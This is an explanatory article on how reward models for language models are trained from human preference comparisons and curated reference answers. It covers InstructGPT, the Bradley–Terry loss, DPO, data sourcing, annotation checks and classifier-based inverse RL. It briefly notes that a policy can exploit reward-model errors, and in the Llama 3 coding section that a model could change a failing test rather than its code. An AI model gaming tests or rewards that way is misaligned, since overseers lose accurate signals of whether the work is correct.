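# Reward models trained on curated high-quality answers: how the preference data is gathered and why it takes so much labour

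## What a reward model learns and where good answers come in

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to improve a language model, called the policy in this setting. They either train the policy to produce answers that score well, or have it generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Usually, annotators (people paid to write, compare or grade answers) pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and engineers train the reward model on many thousands of these choices. Most projects also gather reference answers, which are high-quality examples that people write or select. Both kinds of data take human labour, but they serve different purposes.

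### Why nobody writes the rule by hand

A chess program can be scored by counting its wins, but there is no such count for writing good answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with an engineer who wants a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write that function. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what the engineer wanted. Yet anyone who watches the robot can see whether the table is clean. Learning from human preferences depends on people often being able to recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate.

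The obvious hand-written rule for scoring text is to count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE, a long-standing measure for summaries, does roughly that. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested how often ROUGE favoured the same summary as annotators when comparing two, where chance gives 50%. ROUGE matched the annotators' choice about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated reference summaries. On summaries from the paper's improved models, it matched about 50% of the time, while the paper's reward models matched 62% of the time. ROUGE therefore stopped being useful as the summaries improved, which is when training most depends on an accurate measure. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the same reason for learning from people: the goals are "complex and subjective",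 and simple automatic metrics do not fully capture them.

### The three-stage recipe

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier GPT-3, set the pattern that later work follows or departs from. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as annotators and went through three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Annotators wrote reference answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which came from customers and some from the annotators themselves. Training then taught GPT-3 to reproduce these answers word by word.
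2. **Reward modelling.** For about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine answers that the models had generated. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each is a preference pair, with one answer chosen and the other rejected, and the reward model learned from these pairs.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody wrote or ranked anything. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

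In the third stage, training subtracts from each score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the SFT model. This penalty is β × log(probability of the answer under the current policy ÷ its probability under the SFT model), where β sets the strength. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Optimising the policy too far against the score leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising but real quality stalls or drops.

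Annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning alone improved on GPT-3, and adding the reward model and reinforcement learning improved the answers further.

Stiennon and colleagues argue that comparisons can add to good written answers because imitation has two weaknesses. Word-by-word training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it pushes the model to imitate the poor examples in the set along with the good ones. People also often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These results do not show how comparisons perform against an equal effort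 spent on writing more reference answers. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to test this but could not, because their data collection had already cost too much.

The method began with work on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward model to their choices, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models, using annotators' choices of the best of four texts. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach a positive or descriptive style, but after 60,000 choices on summarization the models still mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some annotators used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues then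 used larger models, supervised their annotators closely and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation.

### The network and its loss

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next word. To make a reward model, engineers replace the last layer with one that has a single output, a score computed as a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. Liu and colleagues give the example of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, whose list has 4,096 numbers. The network processes the prompt and the whole answer before it returns a score. Training usually adjusts all of its weights, but only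 the new layer starts untrained. Ouyang and colleagues started from an SFT model and used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

Annotators never supply the scores themselves. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for absolute numbers and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. The scores have to come out of the choices, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, makes the connection:

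P(chosen answer preferred) = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, as Christiano and colleagues note: the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the difference is 1. The model therefore gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the annotator had picked the other answer, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, which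 is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

A mistaken label therefore changes the model more than a correct one does when the model already ranks the two answers correctly. To partly guard against this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. People occasionally make mistakes even when one option is plainly better, but without this assumption the formula treats such mistakes as almost impossible.

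Only the difference between scores enters the loss, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same predicted preference (0.73) and the same loss (0.31) as any other pair that differs by 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state that shifting the scores by any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A reward model's zero point is therefore a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their annotators' written answers. Comparisons within each prompt also don't guarantee that a score of 1.2 means the same on one prompt as on another.

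A reward model learns nothing from comparing two identical answers. They receive the same score whatever the weights are, so the predicted probability stays at 0.5 and the loss at 0.69. If an annotator calls two different answers equally good, the model does learn, because that label draws their scores together. Liu and colleagues express the information in a comparison as the product of two factors. The first grows with the distance between the two answers in the network's internal representation. The second is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Comparing near-paraphrases, or a good answer with gibberish, therefore mostly wastes an annotator's time, which is best spent on pairs that differ in substance and whose order the model cannot yet predict confidently.

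Thirty-six pairs from one ranking carry less information than 36 separate judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this.

### Three uses of a reference answer

SFT uses reference answers directly, as text to copy. They can also feed a reward, in three ways.

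Developers can make a preference pair without paying anyone to compare answers by setting a reference answer against one of the policy's own and labelling the reference as better. The label is correct only if the reference is in fact better. Stiennon and colleagues included reference summaries among the candidates but had annotators judge them. The 61% result supports that choice, because automatically favouring the reference would have contradicted the annotators on most of those pairs.

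A reference answer can also be a positive example for a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers. The classifier's output is then used as the score, so no preference comparisons are needed. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older, related method used in robotics, infers a reward from demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons because such methods do not directly apply to tasks that people cannot demonstrate.

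A good answer can also be the reference a judge uses to score another answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using this method for part of the training of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given a reference answer to each prompt and scored the new model's answer against it. This method tolerates differences in format that could cause a strict rule to mark an answer wrong. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested the idea on open-ended requests, with models that judged their own answers during training. Judging with references gave better results than judging without them or SFT on the same references, and about the same results as training on ArmoRM, a strong reward model. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn more from a reference answer than it does by imitating it, though someone still has to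 supply a good reference for every training prompt.

### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

Preference data can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but takes N answers' worth of computing for each one delivered. According to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), best-of-N tends in the limit toward the same goal as the third stage of the recipe, a high score with a penalty for drift. Because best-of-N is simple, researchers also use it to test a reward. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries this way with increasing N, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with their reward models.

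Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. They begin with a known result: for any reward and any β, the policy that best balances score against drift has an exact formula. Solved for the reward, the formula reads

score = β × log(probability under the best policy ÷ probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

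The last term takes a great deal of computation, but it cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. The remaining terms, which use the policy's own probabilities, can then replace the scores in the loss above. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied score difference is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the implied probability of preference is 0.53.

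In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue. Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can still do better when preference data are scarce or the preference formula describes people's preferences poorly. DPO takes less computing and engineering but needs the same preference pairs, so choosing it makes little difference to the labour of gathering data.

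### Beside automatic checks

For mathematics and code, developers often need no learned reward, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the scoring rule from a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model: 2 points for an answer that fully matches, −1.5 for a mismatch, −2 for a missing or unreadable answer, and 1 point added or subtracted for the format. Such a check is instant, nearly free and gives the same result every time. A learned reward model is an approximation, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises making tasks checkable wherever possible and keeping learned rewards for what mostly cannot be checked, such as open-ended helpfulness.

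Training on checkable tasks alone may leave a model weaker on open-ended requests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared four training runs from the same base model, two using automatic checks and two using a reward model. All four raised the score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 71.6 to between 77.6 and 81.0. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the run with a reward model and chat prompts scored 77.0 and the run with checked mathematics scored 62.8, after both scores were corrected for length and formatting. These two runs differed in their prompts as well as their rewards, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the reward model.

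Large developers combine the methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules for mathematics and code alongside a learned reward model. The reward model checks free-form answers against a known correct answer and scores creative writing without a reference. Qwen3's developers used a similar mix, but had the prompted Qwen2.5 model score answers against references and reserved their trained reward model for prompts without one. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, reward models and language models that write out their evaluations, and uses human-written answers to steer style.

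*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) abandons the reward model that returns a single number, because it needs extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself grades answers using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Its developers report that a minimal but diverse set of human annotations is enough. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though they are often only partly documented. A drawback of rubrics, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that they depend strongly on the quality of the model that applies them.

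## Where the high-quality answers come from

Developers pay annotators to write reference answers, collect them from websites, generate them with a stronger model, or have people correct a model's answers. Large projects usually combine these methods. Whether an answer is good depends on the prompt, so developers start by finding prompts.

### Choosing the prompts

When Ouyang and colleagues began work on InstructGPT, customers seldom sent GPT-3 the plain instructions that the researchers wanted to train on, so annotators wrote the first prompts. They wrote tasks of any kind, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. Later prompts came from customers who tried early InstructGPT models on a test page, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on what they typed. The researchers took at most 200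 prompts from each user, dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and removed personal information.

Annotators supplied 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts that had written answers, and customers supplied the other 1,430. The prompts are less varied than the total suggests, because the researchers made several training examples from the same instruction by pairing it with different selections of its worked examples.

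The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won 30% of comparisons against the model trained to imitate the annotators' roughly 13,000 answers, and the T0 model won 27%. The researchers attribute this to the public collections' focus on tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The collections' answers also differed from the annotators', so prompts may not account for the whole gap.

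Later projects could draw on public logs of conversations with chatbots. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chipmaker Nvidia took prompts from ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, and from WildChat, a similar set of about a million. A filter removed unsafe requests, and annotators skipped prompts that still contained personal details such as names and addresses. For the earlier *HelpSteer* (2023), the data company Scale AI created about half of the prompts, and the rest came from templates.

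Prompts also have to become more complex as the model improves, as they did over the six rounds of training described in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For mathematics, Meta's engineers listed skills, identified those the model was bad at, and asked people for questions that required those skills.

### Answers written to order

Ouyang and colleagues screened their writers in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked sets of answers, and the researchers measured how often the candidates agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers set soft cutoffs of roughly 75% agreement on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third, but made the final choice by judgement.

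These writers' answers were short, averaging 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for annotators' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Professional work takes far longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 pieces of work from 44 occupations for an OpenAI test of AI models. Although the work was not collected as training data, the process shows what commissioning professional work involves. Every contributor had at least four years' experience in the occupation, with an average of 14. Contributors passed a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. A task took an expert seven hours on average, and some took weeks.

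The annotator who writes an answer is not the person who asked the question, so a well-written answer can address the wrong question. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Of the training prompts that annotators did answer, they still marked about 5% as ambiguous.

The instructions to annotators also affect which answers count as good. The researchers told annotators to put helpfulness first for the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the trained policy in the final evaluations.

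Having people read very long documents and write questions and answers about them takes so much labour that Meta's engineers found it largely impractical. They relied mostly on earlier versions of Llama 3 to produce that material.

### Answers found online

Websites hold millions of answers that people wrote for their own reasons. Collecting them costs little, but a developer needs a way to tell which ones are good.

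Stiennon and colleagues took their summaries from Reddit, where users often end a long post with a short version marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They started with a public dataset of about 3 million such posts. They kept only forums whose topics a general reader would understand, and only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would have less effect on judgements of quality. These and other filters left 123,169 posts. Nobody had graded the summaries; the researchers assumed that people could summarise their own posts.

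That assumption often fails. In one example from the paper, a man writes that he is nervous and excited about his first ever date. In his own summary, he says he is "terrified" and calls it a first date "after 3 years in a relationship". The summary from the model trained with human feedback keeps both the first date and the mixed feelings. In the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand.

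Votes are a more direct sign of quality. Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset that Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues released in 2023, contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to law. Both comments in a pair answer the same post, and the one with the higher score counts as better. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the researchers kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later and had less time to collect votes. They also required a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment, and left out comments by moderators and by the person who wrote the post.

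The timestamp rule removes only one source of bias. Scores are public, and a high score attracts further votes, so the total is not a count of independent opinions. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. The dataset's makers warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. They make an exception for the history forum, where strict moderators expect sources.

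A wide margin of votes makes a label more trustworthy. On the cooking forum data, a model trained only on pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score predicted the outcome of closer votes more accurately than a model trained on all the pairs. This suggests that many of the labels based on close votes were noise.

### Answers from a stronger model

By 2024, models wrote most of the answers that other models learned to copy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes training data for SFT that was largely model-generated, with small amounts of human-curated material. In the part covering languages other than English, human annotations made up 2.4%. (The section on handing comparisons to AI models takes up the difference in cost.)

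For this to work, the source has to be better than the student. Meta's smaller models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, improved significantly at coding when they learned from a larger model's answers. The largest, with 405 billion, gained nothing from its own and sometimes got worse. Meta's engineers solved this by adding information that the model did not already have, namely what happened when its code ran:

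1. The model wrote a programming problem inspired by a random piece of real code, and then a solution.
2. Standard tools checked the solution for errors in syntax and style.
3. The model wrote tests for the solution, and the engineers' system ran them.
4. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and tried again.

Only exchanges that passed every check went into the training data, about a million in total. In about 20% of them, the model's first solution was wrong and the model corrected it. Passing the checks does not prove that a solution is correct, because after a failed test the model could change the test instead of the code.

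For requests that involved no code to run, Meta's engineers used best-of-N. The policy generated 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model picked one as the reference. Any fault in the reward model can therefore pass into the references, and from there into the next policy. The generated text also overused features such as emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so the engineers wrote rules to remove or balance them.

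For some of the coding data, an earlier Llama 3 model gave each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and the engineers kept only answers with both. This strict filter mostly removed answers to hard prompts, so performance on benchmarks fell. The engineers then had the answers to the hardest problems revised until they passed the filter.

A developer can also choose a source by reputation. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, 65 models answer each prompt and a selection step keeps five of the answers, always including GPT-4's, to ensure "at least one high-quality response" per prompt. GPT-4 was a strong model when it appeared in 2023, but it could still get a prompt wrong, and the selection step doesn't check for that. A policy can also become better than the model that supplies its references, just as GPT-4's successors have become better than GPT-4.

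### Model answers that people correct

Editing combines a model's speed in drafting with a person's ability to spot mistakes. Llama 3's annotators first chose the better of two answers. For some prompts, they then improved the chosen answer, either by rewriting parts of it or by telling the model what to change. The edited answer ranked above both originals, and the chosen answer ranked above the rejected one, so each of these prompts gave the reward model three preference pairs instead of one.

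Wang and colleagues had one group of people comment on answers and another edit them. For each answer, three to five annotators each wrote 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful it was and why. The researchers sent the three comments that agreed most closely to the second group, who used them to edit the answer. They left out answers that most annotators had called perfect, because there was nothing to fix, and those that most had called unhelpful, because they needed rewriting from scratch. This produced corrected versions of 14,461 answers. Edits added an average of 782 characters to code and 34 to general answers. The additions to code were probably comments, explanations and unusual cases that the first version had missed.

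Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback they were meant to follow and changed what they personally disliked. On average, these bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters, while good edits of the same answers lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors cut text because deleting is easier than writing. After the editors redid these tasks properly, the researchers had 3,274 answers with both a bad edit and a good one. They used these as preference pairs to train a model to tell good edits from bad ones.

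A corrected answer is better than the original only if the correction was sound, so the label "edited beats chosen" needs checking like any other. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to imitate the editors often returned the original answer unchanged, because most of the words in an edited answer are the same as before and copying them achieves a low loss under word-by-word training. The researchers countered this by adding pairs in which the unedited answer was the rejected one.

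### Checks before an answer counts as a reference

An error in a reference does more damage than an error in an ordinary candidate, because the policy may copy it and a judge may score other answers against it. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) measured the effect on scoring in translation. It replaced the names of people and places in human references with other names, then scored the same machine translations against the correct and altered versions. A sound measure should score a translation higher against the correct reference. chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, gave a higher score against the altered reference in 98% of cases. The two best measures, both trained on human judgements, did so in 23% and 27%.

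Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to check facts online but forbade them to use language models, since a model could make the same mistake the annotator was meant to catch. Annotators for science and coding needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience in software engineering. Even so, annotators who check only the claims that look doubtful will miss errors that are stated confidently.

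At least two people at Scale AI reviewed each *HelpSteer* annotation, in addition to automated checks. Each *GDPval* task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions between them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which adds comparisons to the *HelpSteer3* answers, removed a pair if even one annotator judged that neither answer was valid. Both Nvidia projects also discard the annotations that disagree most with the rest. Wang and colleagues found in early examples that the outlying annotation was usually mistaken, but the rule also discards the occasional annotation from someone who alone noticed a real fault.

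Comparing the openings of prompts catches only near-identical duplicates. Meta's engineers also grouped whole conversations by meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts). Within each group, they ranked the conversations by quality multiplied by difficulty and went down the list, keeping only those that were not too similar to any already kept. The quality scores came from the reward model and from a prompted Llama 3 model. The two often disagreed, and the engineers accepted an example if either rated it highly, because this found the most good examples in their own test.

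A model that has seen the test questions during training will look better than it is. Ouyang and colleagues therefore divided their data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. Splitting prompts at random would have put nearly identical requests from one customer in both sets. Stanford's dataset is split by Reddit post for the same reason, since comments on one post appear in many pairs. Wang and colleagues took their general and science prompts from WildChat partly to avoid overlap with an earlier Nvidia dataset that used ShareGPT.

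Being able to read an answer does not give a developer the right to train on it or publish it. The researchers who built the Reddit dataset had no written agreement with the company. They point out that users own their comments and that Reddit's terms grant only a revocable licence to copy and display them. Answers written by models also carry conditions. Wang and colleagues used only models whose licences permit commercial use, and made a separate contract with Mistral for two of them. When a prompt was a multi-turn conversation, they replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from these models to keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset.

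### Whether human answers are still better

None of these checks shows that a human reference is better than the policy's own answer, and Stiennon and colleagues found that it often wasn't. Annotators preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 65% after a correction for length that lowered it by about 5 points. On a scale of 1 to 7, annotators gave the top grade to 45% of the larger model's summaries, 23% of the references, and 20% of the summaries from a model of the same size trained only to imitate the references.

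A model's answers can therefore be better than the reference answers. Imitation made the model's answers about as good as those of the people it copied, and learning from comparisons made them better. However, the model had trained on the preferences of this project's annotators, whereas the Reddit users had written for other readers and never saw the grading criteria.

Automatically labelling the reference as better than the model's answer is therefore unreliable. These labels would have been wrong 43% of the time even against a model trained only to imitate the references. A reward model trained on them would learn to recognise how Reddit users write, and would penalise answers that improve on it. The labels also become less accurate as the policy improves, because the references stay the same.

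Translation shows this happening over three years. The annual WMT evaluations include the human reference among the competing systems, without exempting it from the annotators who mark errors. Kim and colleagues gathered the results:

| Year | Languages | Rank of human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two references) | 30.3% |
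| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two references) | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

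The annotators and guidelines changed between years, so the error rates are not directly comparable, and only English to German appears in all three years. Still, stronger competition seems to explain the ranks better than careless translation does. The Spanish reference finished eighth despite having the lowest error rate in the table. A rank also describes a whole set of translations, so the human version of a particular sentence may still be the best one. This is a reason to compare individual answers before labelling them.

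In office work, models passed the experts within months. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare unlabelled pieces of work on 220 *GDPval* tasks. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human expert 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include ties, so the share of tasks on which the model's work was better is lower. The tasks also suit models, because each prompt contains everything needed and the test leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues or on unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models less context, performance fell. OpenAI has since moved to an internal test with longer assignments, GDPval v2. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT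 Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the model it replaced. This result compares models only with each other, not with people.

Even in medicine, specialists may not write the best answers. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians compared their answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. However, OpenAI was testing its own product on conversations it had chosen. The comparison also left out model answers corrected by a person, like those Llama 3's annotators produced,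 which may well be better than either the physicians' or the models' answers.

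## Learning a reward from good answers alone

A developer who already has reference answers could skip collecting comparisons if the references were enough to define a reward. Some methods train a classifier to tell references from the policy's answers and use its output as the score. Others score each answer by its similarity to a reference. Both can improve a policy whose answers are clearly worse than the references. On problems with one right answer, classifiers have performed nearly as well as automatic checks, but counting the words shared with a reference does poorly on mathematics, where a right answer can be written in several ways. On open-ended requests, both approaches can give misleading scores because an answer can resemble a good one without being good.

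### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, which should be close to the best possible under that reward. For a language model, the expert's behaviour is the set of reference answers.

The derivation starts from the formula behind DPO, which gives the best policy for any scoring function. The aim is to find the scoring function whose best policy would make the references most likely. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the gradient for improving it:

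gradient = (1/β) × (average gradient of the score on references − average gradient of the score on the policy's answers)

Each update raises the scores of the reference answers and lowers the scores of the policy's own answers. Once the two sets of answers look the same, the averages cancel and the scores stop changing.

SFT also makes the references more likely, but it differs from training on a learned reward in two ways. During SFT, the model always continues text from a reference, whereas in use it continues its own text, including its own mistakes. A learned reward scores complete answers that the policy wrote itself. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) explain in *Inverse-RLignment* that SFT also penalises the policy heavily for giving any reference a low probability, so the policy spreads its probability over every kind of answer in the data. Training against a classifier instead penalises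 the policy for writing answers unlikely to appear among the references, so it can concentrate on a narrower range of good answers.

### The classifier method

The basic method has five steps:

1. Collect reference answers to a set of prompts.
2. Have the policy answer the same prompts.
3. Train a classifier, the discriminator, to output a number D between 0 and 1, with references labelled 1 and the policy's answers labelled 0.
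4. Train the policy with log D as the reward, usually with the penalty for drift described earlier.
5. Retrain the classifier on the policy's recent answers, and repeat.

A formula gives the output of an ideal classifier. Let p_ref be the probability that a reference has certain features, and p_policy the probability that one of the policy's answers has them. With equal numbers of both, training chooses D to maximise

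p_ref × log D + p_policy × log(1 − D)

The derivative is p_ref/D − p_policy/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives

D = p_ref / (p_ref + p_policy)

Suppose the classifier can detect only whether an answer is long, and that 80% of references and 40% of the policy's answers are long. A long answer gets D = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67, and a short one gets 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. With log D as the reward, a long answer gets a reward about 0.98 higher than a short one. Quality doesn't affect the score, so a long answer full of errors gets a higher reward than a short, correct one.

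A fixed classifier keeps rewarding length however long the answers become. Retraining it limits this effect. Once 80% of the policy's answers are long, D is 0.5 for every answer and length no longer affects the reward. If the policy overshoots and makes 95% of its answers long, a retrained classifier gives long answers 0.46 and short ones 0.80, which pushes the policy back toward shorter answers.

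The classifier learns to tell whether an answer came from the references or the policy, which on some tasks also indicates whether the answer is right. If every reference gives the correct product of two numbers and the policy is right half the time, an ideal classifier gives a correct answer 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 and a wrong one 0. On open-ended requests, the classifier can penalise an improvement. Suppose some questions contain a false assumption, which 1% of the references and 3% of the policy's answers point out. An answer that points it out then gets D = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25, although doing so makes the answer better.

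### PARED: a classifier with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes a version simple enough to inspect, called PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote the reference answers rather than people. PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are grades for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model, Gemma 3 27B. One is the answer's length, and the other five measure how much of the text belongs to each of five topics that an algorithm found in the data. The classifier is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 terms, each with a weight that an engineer can read.

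The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-5.1 answered each one twice, once for an adult and once for a child, producing a larger set of 4,000 reference answers and a smaller set of 500. The researchers fitted one classifier per audience and trained a single policy for both. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the results on 400 new prompts per audience. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and counted a pair as a tie if its choice changed with the order. The win rates exclude ties.

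The classifiers were good at recognising references. The researchers measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reference scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the policy. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. On new answers, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. The policy in this test was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

Choosing good answers was harder. When the classifier picked the best of 16 answers from gpt-oss-20b, its choice beat another of the 16, picked at random, only 58.2% of the time. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which is within the margin of error of chance. Wiliński and colleagues point out that the 16 answers were similar, which left little to gain from choosing among them. The classifier had also learned to tell one model from another, but here it had to rank answers from the same model. A further test suggests that this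 difference matters. The AUC had been 0.875 for the two audiences together, but it fell to 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the references and one without.

Training gave larger gains. The table shows how often each policy beat the model it started from, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Training | 4,000 references | 500 references |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
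| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then DPO with references as the chosen answers | 82.0% | not tested |
| Maximising Gemma's two grades | 72.4% | not tested |
| SFT, then maximising Gemma's two grades | 73.8% | not tested |

With 4,000 references, PARED worked best when added to SFT and did worse than SFT when used instead of it. With 500, it did better than SFT even on its own. However, two of its eight features are quality grades from an AI model, so the reward doesn't come from the references alone. Without SFT, maximising the average of the two grades did as well as PARED, so the classifier added nothing. After SFT, the classifier helped a great deal with this policy, but not when the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B as the policy. There, SFT followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, while SFT followed by maximising the grades won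 75.9%.

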